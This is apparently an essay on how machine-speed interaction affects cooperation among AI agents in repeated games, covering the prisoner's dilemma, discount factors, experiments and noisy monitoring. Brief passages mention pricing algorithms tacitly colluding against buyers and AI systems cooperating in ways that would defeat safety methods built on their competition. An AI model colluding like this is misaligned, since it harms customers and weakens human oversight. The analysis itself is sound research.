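# Machine-speed interaction and cooperation among AI agents in repeated games

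## Repeated games, punishment and what machine speed means

In a repeated game, the same players face the same situation many times, and each can react to what the others did before. Economists, political scientists and biologists use repeated games to explain how self-interested parties can keep an agreement that no court enforces, because whoever cheats is treated worse in later rounds. Software now plays such games too. Trading programs interact on the same exchanges all day, and pricing programs track the same rivals' prices. AI agents, which are programs that take a general instruction and carry out a many-step plan with little supervision, have begun to buy, sell and bargain. Many of these programs work at machine speed, meaning that they act, observe and respond faster than a person can follow or intervene.

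There are good arguments both that this speed strengthens cooperation among the agents and that it weakens it. If a rival can punish cheating within a millisecond, an agent gains almost nothing by cheating, so fast agents should have little reason to try it. But an agent that responds within a millisecond has only a millisecond's worth of evidence, which may be poor, and there is no time to ask whether the supposed cheating was an accident. One agent's reaction can also trigger the next agent's, in a cascade that makes a small event large.

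### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, A and B, each choose to cooperate or to defect, without knowing what the other will choose. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, used these payoffs, with A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
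| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition can change this, provided nobody knows which round will be the last. If the players know, both defect in the last round because there are no later payoffs to protect. Since cooperating in the round before can't change that, they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When the end is open, defecting now can lower a player's later payoffs. How much that loss matters now depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. It lies between 0 and 1, and Axelrod says it is below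 1 because players prefer to have their payoffs sooner and because the relationship may end before the next round. Three points in every round are then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). The shadow of the future is the weight that later rounds have in a choice made now.

Suppose B plays grim trigger, the strategy of cooperating until the other player defects once and then defecting for ever. A can cooperate throughout and collect 3/(1 − δ). Or A can defect, collect 5 once, and get 1 in every round after that, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation pays at least as well when

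3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

With these payoffs, then, the next round has to matter at least half as much as the present one.

Tit-for-tat is milder. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and it won both of the computer tournaments that Axelrod ran, against fourteen entries in the first and sixty-two in the second. Because it forgives, A has a further option, which is to alternate between defecting and cooperating and so earn 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Making that unprofitable takes δ ≥ 2/3, so the gentler punishment needs a longer shadow. Axelrod works through two cases. At δ = 0.9, steady cooperation with tit-for-tat earns 30 points, steady defection 14 and alternation 26.3. At δ = 0.3 the order flips: 4.3 for cooperation, 5.4 for defection and 5.5 for alternation. (The book prints 6.2 for that last number, apparently a slip, since the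 formula behind the 26.3 gives 5.5.)

When δ is high enough, two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The same is true of two players who both use tit-for-tat. But Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that, of the two equilibria, only grim trigger's is "subgame perfect", so each player still finds it worthwhile to carry out the punishment after a defection. A player using tit-for-tat may prefer not to punish.

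A high δ makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Roughly, under the folk theorem (really a family of theorems), if the players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of average payoffs can last in equilibrium, as long as the game can generate it and each player gets more than the others could jointly hold that player down to. This includes steady cooperation, but also lopsided deals, such as one in which A defects every fifth round and B puts up with it because a full breakdown would be worse. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every δ, since a player whose partner always defects can do no better than defect too. Conitzer and Oesterheld treat this abundance as a serious problem, because a player still has to work out which of the many equilibria to play. Any effect of machine speed on δ leaves that problem unsolved.

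### The old advice: small steps, frequent dealings

The idea that quicker dealings help cooperation is much older than trading software. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) imagines two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did. If one pays first, the other is tempted not to, and fear of this can prevent the agreement. Schelling proposes dividing the sum into small consecutive contributions. With a hundred instalments of $10,000, for example, neither party ever has more than $10,000 at risk, and each can stop as soon as the other does. Dividing the sum turns a single bargain into something like a repeated game.

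Economists took more than forty years to prove this, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2005) in *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, its background paper for that year's economics prize. The Academy cites a two-player model by Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in which contributions to a shared good can often be substantially higher if the players take turns contributing than if each contributes just once. However, the proofs only partly support Schelling, because contributions reach the fully efficient level only under strong extra assumptions, such as that players don't discount the future at all.

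Schelling also saw that small steps can help a cheat. If the only available punishment is a large one, an offender can cheat in increments too small to provoke it. Dividing an exchange into small steps helps the honest side only when it can divide the punishment as finely as the other side can divide the offence. Making transactions fast and tiny may therefore not be enough to deter cheating.

Axelrod gives a more general version of the advice, which is to make interactions more frequent so that the next meeting comes sooner and counts for more. He considers players who value a payoff two years away half as much as the same payoff now. If they meet every four years, δ is 0.25, and grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation with the payoffs in the table. If they meet every two years, δ is 0.5, which is just enough. Monthly meetings raise it to 0.97. At one meeting per second, δ is below 1 by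 only about one part in ninety million, although the players are exactly as patient as before.

In a short adaptation of the book, Axelrod also argues that the sooner each side can notice what the other did, the more stable cooperation can be, and that arms control agreements can last only if violations are detected soon enough. He began the work believing that one should be slow to anger, and was surprised to find that it is better to respond quickly to a provocation.

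This is the strongest argument for speed, but it depends on two conditions that machines may not meet. First, the frequent dealings have to be with the same partner. Axelrod recommends keeping others away, and gives the example of birds whose territories leave them with just a few neighbours. A program that makes a million trades a day with a million strangers has no future dealings with any of them to lose. Second, the players need to know what happened. Axelrod acknowledges that the basic model leaves out any uncertainty about what the other player did on the previous move.

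### What "faster" can mean

People who say that machines interact "faster" may have any of three changes in mind.

Machine speed can mean a shorter period length, Δ, which is the time an action stays fixed before the player can change it. An exchange that lets traders revise their offers every millisecond has a far smaller Δ than one that lets them do so every minute. A shorter period reduces the gain from cheating for one period, which is about g × Δ if cheating earns extra payoff at a rate g.

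Machine speed can also bring quicker news of what the other player did. If a seller can change prices at any moment but its rival checks only once a day, a price cut can go unnoticed for most of a day. Conitzer observes in *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us* that theorists commonly assume every agent sees every action at once, which makes punishment instant. Catherine Moon and Conitzer dropped that assumption in a 2015 model in which news of a defection has to travel from player to player across a network. As they gradually changed the conditions, the largest group that could sustain cooperation went suddenly from everyone to no one. A modest change in conditions may therefore have no effect, or it may determine whether anyone in the network can sustain cooperation.

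The remaining possibility is a faster response once the news arrives. A firm may learn of a price cut immediately but need a week for its managers to approve a response. Responding faster doesn't always help cooperation, however. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extended the folk theorem to games in which news arrives after random delays. Their players sustain cooperation partly by waiting to respond until the relevant news has very probably reached everyone.

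A would-be cheater cares about the reaction lag, the total time between one player's move and the other's response. It includes the time the other player takes to learn of the move and decide what to do, plus any wait for the next chance to act. Halving the decision time therefore makes little difference if the other player takes a day to learn of the move.

None of this is patience. Patience concerns how much a player values later payoffs per unit of ordinary time, and the usual measure is the effective discount rate, ρ: the interest rate plus the risk, per unit of time, that the relationship ends. A low ρ means a patient player with a durable relationship. The link to the discount factor is

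δ = e^(−ρΔ).

So δ can be close to 1 because ρ is small or because Δ is small, and we can't tell which from δ alone. For example, a trading program may react in microseconds on behalf of a firm that plans to leave the market by evening. Speed might even raise ρ, if software that can find a new partner in a second is less likely to stay with the old one.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares a lower interest rate, a shorter period and a shorter delay in reporting. The three are equivalent under perfect monitoring, where players see each other's actions exactly, but not under imperfect monitoring, where players see only signals that can mislead. For example, a shop may have to guess from its own sales whether a rival has secretly cut prices. If it makes 400 sales a week and judges once a week, it has a fair amount of evidence. If it is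 open around the clock and judges every hour, it has only two or three sales to go on each time. A lower interest rate would make the owner care more about the future without reducing the evidence behind each judgment.

### Where software agents already meet

The pace varies widely by setting. On financial exchanges, the fastest trading programs react within microseconds. The best-known accident, the flash crash of May 2010, also happened there. Programs that reset prices in online shops usually work in minutes or hours. Agents that run on large language models typically need seconds or minutes for each step, because they must generate text and often use other software before they act.

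Only the first of these is too fast for a person to follow move by move. With the others, whether a person can keep up depends on the number of moves. A manager can check one price that changes hourly, but not ten thousand. People often take thirty seconds over a short reply, but two agents replying at that pace can finish a forty-message negotiation in twenty minutes, while both their owners are in a meeting.

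Language-model agents are the newest players in repeated games. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe agents that shop for people by researching a market, comparing prices and making the purchase, and agents that negotiate, possibly with other AI agents. They cite experiments in which language models bargained broadly as the theory of alternating offers predicts. Algorithms already set prices on digital platforms, and Hadfield and Koh expect AI agents to extend this practice. But they found few tests of how AI agents perform when they interact with each other, and they warn that a developer can't be sure what goal an agent is pursuing.

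Axelrod's framework doesn't need rational players; it applies to players that act on habit or rules of thumb, and even to bacteria. But something has to steer them towards strategies that do well, whether that is calculation, learning or the replacement of strategies that do badly. Otherwise the prospect of punishment won't deter defection, however quickly the punishment comes.

"Cooperation" here means only that the players do better than they would by defecting on each other, and it can help or harm everyone else. Two delivery agents that keep their promises to each other probably help their customers as well. Two sellers that hold their prices above the competitive price (the one they would reach if each did the best it could in a single round, ignoring later ones) are also cooperating, but their buyers pay more. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers do it through mutual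 restraint, without an agreement. Hadfield and Koh report that pricing algorithms have done it both in the laboratory and in real markets. Axelrod noted that most corruption is also cooperation from the participants' point of view, and proposed applying the theory in reverse to prevent it. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that some proposed AI safety methods depend on AI systems competing with one another and could fail if the systems cooperated instead.

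## Faster punishment when every move is visible

Speed has its best chance of helping cooperation when each player sees exactly what the other did. Nobody then punishes an innocent partner, and what remains is whether punishment comes soon enough to make cheating unprofitable. (When players see only signals that can mislead, faster play can do harm.)

### How soon punishment has to come

Suppose two agents each earn payoff at a rate π while both cooperate, and nothing while both defect. An agent that defects while its partner still cooperates earns π + g. Each action stays fixed for a period of length Δ. Both agents discount later payoffs at the effective rate ρ and play grim trigger.

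Steady cooperation is then worth π/ρ. A cheater earns π + g for one period and nothing afterwards, because the partner has seen the defection and never cooperates again. With discounting, that one period is worth (π + g)(1 − e^(−ρΔ))/ρ. The ρ underneath cancels, so cooperation pays at least as well as cheating when

(π + g)(1 − e^(−ρΔ)) ≤ π.

This is the same as e^(−ρΔ) ≥ g/(π + g), and taking logarithms gives

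ρΔ ≤ ln(1 + π/g).

Since e^(−ρΔ) is the discount factor δ, the result agrees with the earlier one for Axelrod's payoffs. With those payoffs, π and g are both 2 when measured relative to the 1 point each player gets for mutual defection, so δ must be at least 1/2.

For example, suppose π = g and the relationship lasts an hour on average, so that ρ = 1 per hour (interest hardly matters over an hour). The logarithm of 2 is about 0.693, so Δ can be at most about 0.693 hours, or 42 minutes. Two agents can therefore sustain cooperation if they can change their actions every half hour, but not if they can do so only once an hour, because each would then gain more by cheating than by cooperating.

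With the same relationship, we can also ask how large a temptation grim trigger can deter at each pace:

| Period length Δ | Largest g that grim trigger can deter |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.16π |
| 1 hour | 0.58π |
| 42 minutes | π |
| 1 minute | about 60π |
| 1 second | about 3,600π |
| 1 millisecond | about 3.6 million π |

Most of the benefit of faster punishment comes well before machine speed. Someone who checks once a minute can deter any cheating whose extra gain is less than 60 times the extra gain from cooperating, and few temptations are that large. Very short periods matter more when the relationship is short. Two programs that deal with each other for ten seconds on average need to respond within about seven seconds, or within about seven milliseconds if they deal for only ten milliseconds.

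If the partner takes longer than one period to respond, the whole reaction lag takes the place of Δ in the formula.

### When faster play makes no difference

The calculation holds ρ fixed, which means that the risk of the relationship ending depends on elapsed time. Sometimes it depends on the number of rounds instead. Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015), in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*, ran games with a random end, which they described to participants as a lottery using a box of 1,000 balls, 8 of them white. A ball is drawn every 0.16 seconds and then put back, and the game ends at the first white ball, after 20 seconds on average. If the draws came twice as fast, the experimenters would have to remove four white balls to keep the average at 20 seconds, and so keep the risk per unit of time constant. With all eight left in, the average game would last 10 seconds and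 contain as many draws as before, so a player would have no more rounds to lose by cheating than at the slower pace.

If a relationship ends with a fixed chance q after every round, δ equals (1 − q)e^(−rΔ), where r is the interest rate and Δ is the length of a round. Shortening the rounds reduces only the discounting due to interest, so δ approaches 1 − q but never exceeds it. With π = g, cooperation needs δ ≥ 1/2. If q = 0.6, δ can't rise above 0.4, so cooperation fails however short the rounds are.

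For software agents, the effect of speed depends on why a relationship ends. If a firm replaces its pricing program every few months, the risk of ending is per unit of time, and faster play fits more rounds in before the change. If a marketplace moves an agent to a new partner after 60% of its deals, the risk is per round, and a faster agent only goes through its partners sooner. Replacing a program need not end the relationship if the new program works for the same owner and the partner judges it by the old program's record.

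Cheating can also bring a single prize instead of a stream of extra payoff. An agent with access to a shared account, for example, could empty it in one transfer. Call the prize G, and suppose the agent gets nothing from the relationship afterwards. Cooperation then pays only if

G ≤ π/ρ,

and Δ has dropped out. If cooperation earns $10 an hour and the relationship lasts an hour on average, the relationship is worth $10. A prize of $9 is too small to tempt the agent and a prize of $11 is large enough, however quickly the partner responds. Faster play helps only indirectly, if the partners get more business done per hour and π rises. Schelling's instalments do more, because they shrink G itself, but some prizes don't divide. An agent that has seen the highest price the other side would accept knows all of it at once.

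Copying makes this worse if each copy pursues only its own payoff. When an owner makes a copy for one task and then deletes it, the copy has almost no future payoff to lose, so nearly any prize exceeds π/ρ. If the copy works for the owner's benefit, the owner's later dealings also count, and the shadow of the future can extend for as long as the owner stays in business.

When agents are anonymous, a partner can't recognise a cheater and punish it the next time they meet. The cheater's later payoffs are then the same as an honest agent's, so defecting is the best choice in every encounter. Suppose a thousand copies of one agent trade in a market where partners can't tell them apart. A partner cheated by one copy can punish all thousand or none. Punishing all of them could deter a common owner, but if the copies have different owners, it mostly hurts the innocent. A record that follows each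 agent from partner to partner would help if a cheater couldn't escape it by taking a new name.

### Continuous time and a known end

In relationships with no fixed end, the condition for cooperation holds for any finite g as Δ shrinks towards zero. Cooperation is harder to sustain when players know when the game will end, because they can reason backwards from the last round. A sixty-second game divided into one-millisecond rounds has 60,000 rounds, but fully rational players still defect in all of them.

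In continuous time, the backward reasoning cannot start because there is no last moment before the end. As Friedman and Oprea (2012) explain in *A Continuous Dilemma*, infinitely many moments lie between any given moment and the end. Theorists have had to define what a strategy is here, and different definitions lead to different results.

Simon and Stinchcombe (1989), in *Extensive Form Games in Continuous Time*, treat continuous time as a series of rounds on an infinitely fine grid. They allow only strategies whose outcomes settle on a single limit as the grid gets finer, whichever sequence of grids one uses. For games like the prisoner's dilemma, they also repeatedly discard any strategy that never does better than some alternative and sometimes does worse. The only outcome left is for both players to cooperate the whole time.

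Bergin and Macleod (1993), in *Continuous Time Repeated Games*, find a much larger set of equilibria. In their model, a player can't reverse an action for a short while after taking it, and may settle for slightly less than the best payoff. As both the delay and the payoff shortfall shrink to zero, they obtain a version of the folk theorem, so mutual defection can last as well as cooperation. Instant reaction therefore allows cooperation in their model but doesn't guarantee it, as it does in the other model.

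Roy Radner had taken a more practical approach in 1986 to games with a known number of rounds, asking what happens if players accept slightly less than their best possible payoff. Friedman and Oprea adapt his argument to continuous time. In their version, two cooperators earn 10 each, two defectors earn y each, and a lone defector earns x while the victim gets 0. These payoffs are totals for a whole game spent in that state. The reaction lag, τ, is a fraction of the game's length.

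Suppose your partner will cooperate until some moment you can't predict, and will answer any earlier defection of yours after the lag τ. If you defect much too early, you earn y instead of 10 for a long stretch, and the loss grows with every second. If you never defect first, you lose at most (x + y − 10)τ, no matter when your partner defects. Part of that loss is the y you miss while reacting to your partner's defection, and the rest is the extra x − 10 you could have earned by defecting just before your partner did. With x = 18 and y = 4, the total is 12τ. In a sixty-second game with a one-second lag, that is 0.2 points, compared with the 10 that full cooperation earns. If the lag is an eighth of the game, the loss is 1.5 points.

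A player who will accept losing 0.2 points can therefore cooperate to the end, and a shorter lag makes this easier. But the argument depends on that tolerance. People may well ignore a loss of 2% of their earnings, but a program that calculates exact best responses might not. If its partner is the same kind of program, cooperation could still unravel.

Acting in real time may also undermine cooperation. Friedman and Oprea mention a 1993 model by Huberman and Glance in which players on a grid interact with their neighbours, and cooperation disappears when the players no longer all move at the same time.

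### Sixty-second games in the laboratory

Friedman and Oprea tested these ideas on students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Each student played a series of sixty-second prisoner's dilemmas, with a new anonymous partner every time. In the continuous version, players could switch between cooperating and defecting whenever they liked, and the partner's screen showed the change in under 50 milliseconds. In the one-shot version, only the choice at the end of the minute counted. An intermediate version had eight steps of 7.5 seconds each, and players saw the partner's choice only at the end of each step. All three versions had the same length and possible earnings.

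They used four sets of payoffs. This is the share of time that the median pair spent in mutual cooperation, once players had twelve games of practice behind them:

| Lone defector (x) | Mutual defection (y) | Continuous | Eight steps | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | | 89.3% | 25% | 0% |

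In the eight-step games, cooperation depended heavily on the payoffs. When mutual defection paid 8, nearly as much as cooperating, the median pair never cooperated. In continuous time the payoffs had little effect, as one would expect if cheating lasts too briefly to earn much. The median response to a defection took 0.62 seconds, and a switch to defection nearly always gained less than one cent.

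The players' strategies were more forgiving than grim trigger. The computer chose their starting actions at random, and pairs that didn't begin in mutual cooperation typically reached it within three seconds. When someone defected before the last ten seconds, the defector returned to cooperating in 82% of cases, and the partner usually accepted. Most breakdowns in cooperation came in the last three seconds. A few players found that they could switch to defection and back before their partner noticed, gaining a fraction of a cent each time. This would earn more against a much slower opponent.

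In further sessions the same people played games of 2, 4, 8, 15, 30 and 60 steps, all with x = 18 and y = 4. Friedman and Oprea had by then worked out a prediction from the near-equilibrium argument, on the assumption that players spread their moments of defection evenly over the final stretch of the game. The median share of cooperation should be

1 − √2 × xτ/(10 − y),

which is 1 − 4.24τ with these payoffs. Here τ is the length of a step as a fraction of the game. That gives 47% for eight steps, 72% for fifteen, 86% for thirty and 93% for sixty. For two or four steps the formula goes negative, which means no cooperation. The results followed this almost straight line closely. It's a good test, because the formula came before the data, although many other near-equilibria exist and Friedman and Oprea admit that they haven't fully justified their choice of this one.

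If the line is right, it also limits how much cooperation machine speed can add. Shortening steps from four seconds to two raises cooperation by 14 percentage points, and shortening them to one second adds another 7. Shortening them further, even to microseconds, can add at most 7 more.

Calford and Oprea (2017), in *Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty*, found a similar gradual effect in a different game, in which players chose when to act. Players behaved very differently in continuous time than in discrete steps. Calford and Oprea then added a delay before players could respond. In some settings, standard equilibrium reasoning implies that any delay, however short, should return behaviour to the discrete pattern. Long delays did, but as the delay shrank, people behaved more and more as they had in continuous time. Calford and Oprea attribute this to players' uncertainty about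 what the other will do.

### Known and random endings

Friedman and Oprea's players always knew when the game would end. In experiments with separate rounds, knowing this tends to reduce cooperation. Pedro Dal Bó found in 2005 that people cooperated less in short games with a known end than in games with a random end. Bigoni and colleagues tested whether this still holds when play is fast.

They recruited 240 people, mostly students at the University of Bologna, who each played 23 games against 23 different partners. Two cooperators earned 1 point per second each and two defectors earned nothing, while a lone defector gained 2 and the victim lost 2. Players could change their action about six times a second. The games lasted either 60 or 20 seconds, exactly in some sessions and only on average in others. The table shows the average share of time that players spent cooperating, with medians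 in brackets:

| | Known end | Random end |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 65.5% (84.0%) | 66.9% (84.8%) |
| 20 seconds | 63.3% (79.2%) | 52.3% (47.0%) |

In the long games, knowing when the game would end made no difference to cooperation. In the short ones, players cooperated more when they knew, the reverse of what Dal Bó had found. In games with separate rounds, people usually learn to defect earlier as they come to anticipate the end. In Bologna, pairs instead defected later with experience. In the 60-second games, they stopped cooperating about 18 seconds before the end at first, and only 7 seconds before it in their last few games.

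Bigoni and colleagues attribute the poor result of the short random games to what players learned from them. A cooperator who met a constant defector took about a second and a half to start defecting too, so if the game happened to end after two seconds, the defector came out well ahead. On average, constant defection against such a cooperator earned 0.48 points per second in the short random games, compared with 0.14 in the short games with a known end and 0.06 in the long ones. Two cooperators still earned 1 each, so cooperating was a good bet in every version, but players learned this more slowly in the short random games.

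To test whether cooperation fell because the lengths varied or because players couldn't predict them, they ran another version that used the same sequence of lengths as the short random games but announced each length beforehand. Average cooperation was 57.1%, between the averages for the other two short versions. They conclude that unpredictability reduced cooperation more than variation did. The raw averages suggest that the two effects were roughly equal, and the conclusion relies more on comparisons that adjust for differences between participants and on how many players cooperated at the start.

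The 52% is striking because these games easily met the condition for cooperation. Bigoni and colleagues calculate that people who need a full second to react can sustain cooperation with grim trigger in games that last two seconds on average, and these games lasted twenty. If punishment is already that quick, making it quicker won't do much for two players who don't expect each other to cooperate.

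### More players and finer choices

Expectations are harder to align in a group. Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2014), in *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-goods Experiment*, put people in groups of four and gave each of them 25 tokens. A token was worth 1 point to a player who kept it. A token in the group account paid 0.3 points to every member, including the contributor. If all four gave everything, each earned 30 points instead of 25. But with even one free rider, the other three each got back only 0.9 points for every token they each contributed, and would have earned more if all three had kept their tokens.

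The game lasted ten minutes. Some groups could adjust their contributions continuously, others decided once a minute, and some groups of each kind could chat freely. In a working-paper version of the study, Oprea, Charness and Friedman (2012) report that the median contribution without chat was 0.7 tokens in the once-a-minute groups and 3.9 in the continuous groups. With chat, the medians were 10.8 and 25.

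Without chat, continuous time did little. Contributions were slightly higher, but with five groups in each version the difference could easily be chance, and contributions fell over time in both. In a pair, a player who briefly cooperates and then goes back to defecting is plainly making an offer, but in a group of four, each of the others may think the offer was for someone else or wait to see who answers it. The members also have to agree on when and how hard to punish a free rider, and the punishment hurts everyone in the group.

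Chat largely solved this in continuous time. In three of the groups, all four members made a deal and kept to it for the rest of the game. Buttons with a few ready-made messages, such as a request to one player to give more, had no significant effect. Language-model agents can negotiate in free text, but that takes them seconds, so the fastest trading programs would need to agree beforehand.

These groups had more players than Friedman and Oprea's pairs, and their players could choose from a range of contributions. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, studied these two differences separately. Their 142 participants played prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine, and each game ended at random, after 60 seconds on average. The researchers chose the payoffs so that cooperation needed the same δ in every group size, either 1/2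 or 2/3 depending on the payoff set. The actual δ, counted in steps of a tenth of a second, was 0.998.

Although the condition held by a wide margin, cooperation fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Groups of four or more hardly ever had everyone cooperating at once. Only pairs and groups of three got much better with practice.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann's explanation is that a cooperator in a large group takes a bigger risk. Suppose each player chooses between grim trigger and constant defection, and thinks that each of the others will choose grim trigger with probability p. In the simplest of their payoff sets, where π = g and a lone cooperator also loses that much, a player in a group of N should cooperate if

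p^(N−1) ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

The left side is the chance that all the others cooperate. The right side is about 1/600 in this experiment. In a pair, it is therefore enough for a player to think the partner has a 0.2% chance of cooperating. In a group of nine, the player has to think each of the other eight has a 45% chance, or closer to 60% if we allow for people needing about a second to react.

The same formula shows that speed does little for large groups. If machines cut the step from a tenth of a second to a millisecond, the right side becomes a hundred times smaller. The confidence that a player needs also falls a hundredfold in a pair, but only from 45% to 25% in a group of nine. The formula also assumes that players punish the whole group for one member's defection. Players in this experiment had little alternative, since their screens showed how many members were cooperating but not which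 ones.

In half of the sessions, Martínez-Martínez and Normann replaced the two choices with a slider, so that players could cooperate to any degree. Cooperation was far lower than with two choices, even in pairs, and very few pairs ever reached full cooperation. The slider let players build up cooperation in small steps, as Schelling recommended, but too few were willing to raise their level first. Prices, bids and quantities are more like the slider than two choices, so cooperation in a market would probably be lower than the 90% in Friedman and Oprea's games, even if everyone saw every move at once.

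## Faster play when moves are seen through noise

When players see every move, a shorter period leaves a cheater less time to profit. Under imperfect monitoring, though, a low market price could result from a rival secretly producing too much or from weak demand, so firms sometimes punish each other when none has cheated. Faster play can make these mistaken punishments so frequent that they outweigh the gains from cooperation.

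### The cost of false alarms

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce did the basic calculation in a 1991 paper. As before, two partners each earn π per day while both cooperate, a lone cheater earns π + g, and both earn nothing once cooperation ends. Neither sees what the other does, but both see the same signal at the end of each period, and if it looks bad enough they stop cooperating for good. Let ℓ be the probability of this punishment when one partner has cheated divided by its probability when both have cooperated.

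To deter cheating, the extra risk of punishment has to cost a cheater at least g per day. That extra risk is ℓ − 1 times the risk that honest partners run anyway. Honest partners therefore lose at least g/(ℓ − 1) per day to false alarms, and the most that cooperation can be worth is

π − g/(ℓ − 1).

The severity of the punishment cancels out, because partners could punish twice as harshly but half as often and have the same expected loss. A harsher punishment helps only if it lets them wait for stronger evidence, which raises ℓ.

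A shorter period leaves less evidence for each decision, so ℓ falls. Cheating for one short period also earns less, but that doesn't make up for the weaker evidence, because the partners risk a false alarm at the end of many more periods.

### Bad news and good news

How far ℓ falls depends on the kind of news. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce assume that signals arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate (a Poisson process). For example, two agents might jointly run a help desk where either can save money by answering carelessly. Complaints arrive at an average rate of λ per day if both are careful and at a higher rate, μ, if one is careless. No complaint reveals which agent was at fault.

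If the agents make decisions very often, nearly every period contains either one complaint or none. The chance of a complaint is about λΔ when both are careful and μΔ when one isn't, so ℓ can't exceed μ/λ by much. The harshest thing they can do is to end the partnership at the first complaint. Cooperation is then worth π/(r + λ) in total, where r is the interest rate. A careless agent brings μ − λ extra complaints per day, each of which would destroy that value. As the periods shrink towards zero, cooperation therefore survives only if

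g ≤ (μ − λ)π/(r + λ).

Suppose π = 1, g = 0.5, λ = 1 complaint a day and r = 0.0003 per day, or about 11% a year. If carelessness triples the complaints, so that μ = 3, the condition holds for any g up to almost 2. Cooperation is worth 1 − 0.5/(3 − 1) = 0.75, so false alarms reduce the profit by a quarter.

If carelessness raises complaints only to 1.4 a day, the limit on g is just under 0.4 and cooperation collapses. The extra 0.4 complaints a day have to reduce a careless agent's payoff by 0.5, so each complaint has to reduce it by 1.25. But careful agents also get one complaint a day, so they would lose 1.25, which is more than the 1 they earn.

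If the same two agents instead fix their behaviour for 30 days at a time, the average is 30 complaints per period when both are careful, and the chance of 50 or more is 0.05%. If one agent is careless, the average is 42 and the chance of 50 or more is 12.5%. Punishing only after 50 or more complaints therefore makes ℓ about 240, and cooperation is worth about 0.998.

The partners only need to break up about one in every 27 times they reach 50, because thirty days of carelessness earns an extra 15, while the relationship is worth about 3,300. Even if they broke up every time, cooperation would still be worth about 0.95.

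The agents are equally patient in both cases, and complaints are equally informative. Cooperation broke down because the agents decided more often without getting evidence any faster. If the help desk instead served a thousand times as many customers, so that profits, temptations and complaints all came a thousand times as fast, the agents could collect 30 days' worth of evidence in 43 minutes. Since r would be the same per day, speeding up everything together would have the same effect as lowering the interest rate, which can only help cooperation.

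Cooperation is more fragile when the signals are good news, which arrives less often when an agent cheats. Suppose customers send thanks instead of complaints, on average three times a day if both agents are careful and once a day if one is careless. The best evidence of carelessness is a period without any thanks. With one-day periods, this happens 5% of the time if both are careful and 37% if one isn't, so ℓ is about 7.4 and cooperation is worth 0.92.

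With one-hour periods, silence occurs 88% of the time when both agents are careful and 96% when one is careless, so ℓ is only 1.09 and deterrence would reduce payoffs by 5.8 a day. Cooperation is impossible in this example if periods are shorter than about five hours. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce show that with news of this kind, cooperation always collapses once periods are short enough, however patient the players are.

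These results apply when punishment falls on both partners alike. If the partners can treat each other differently after a bad signal, they may be able to sustain some cooperation where symmetric punishment fails.

### Why fast agents can't simply wait

Having fast agents ignore each day's complaints and review the total once a month may not solve the problem, because they can still change their behaviour between reviews, unlike the agents in the 30-day example.

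Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, explain why such a plan fails. Suppose two firms agree to hold their output down for two periods and then judge each other by the average price over both. If the price is high in the first period, a firm can safely produce more in the second, because the average will probably still be high enough. If the price is low, the firm has a reason to cut back, but so does its rival, and each expects the other to share the burden of preventing a price war. Knowing this, both firms produce more than they agreed to from the start.

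Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce let the players act in every period but release the signals only once every t periods, so the players have to wait before responding to them. They found that if the players are patient enough, the payoff lost to deterrence falls to 1/t of what it is when signals are released every period.

For example, suppose a day has a 10% chance of being bad if both partners are honest and a 20% chance if one cheats. Then ℓ = 2, and with g = 0.5, honest partners lose 0.5 a day to deterrence. Now suppose the results are released every three days, and the partners punish only if all three days were bad. This has a 0.1% chance if both are honest and a 0.2% chance if one of them cheats on one day. With a penalty of 500, the extra 0.1% adds an expected loss of 0.5, which is just enough to deter cheating. Honest partners also lose 0.5 on average, but only once every three days, because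 the same threat deters cheating on each of the three days.

The secrecy is essential because a partner that saw a good result on the first day would know that punishment was impossible and could cheat on the other two days.

The partners' patience limits this approach, because the penalty can't exceed what the relationship is worth to them. At the interest rate used above, the relationship is worth about 2,800, well above a penalty of 500. With results every four days, the same kind of test would need a penalty of 5,000, which is more than they have to lose.

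### When news comes in a continuous trickle

Unlike a complaint, which is a sudden event, a market price can move a little all the time, with no single movement meaning much. Sannikov and Skrzypacz studied two firms that sell identical goods and choose how much to produce. They proved that collusion becomes impossible as the periods shrink if noisy news arrives continuously, firms can react to it quickly, and the price depends only on total output.

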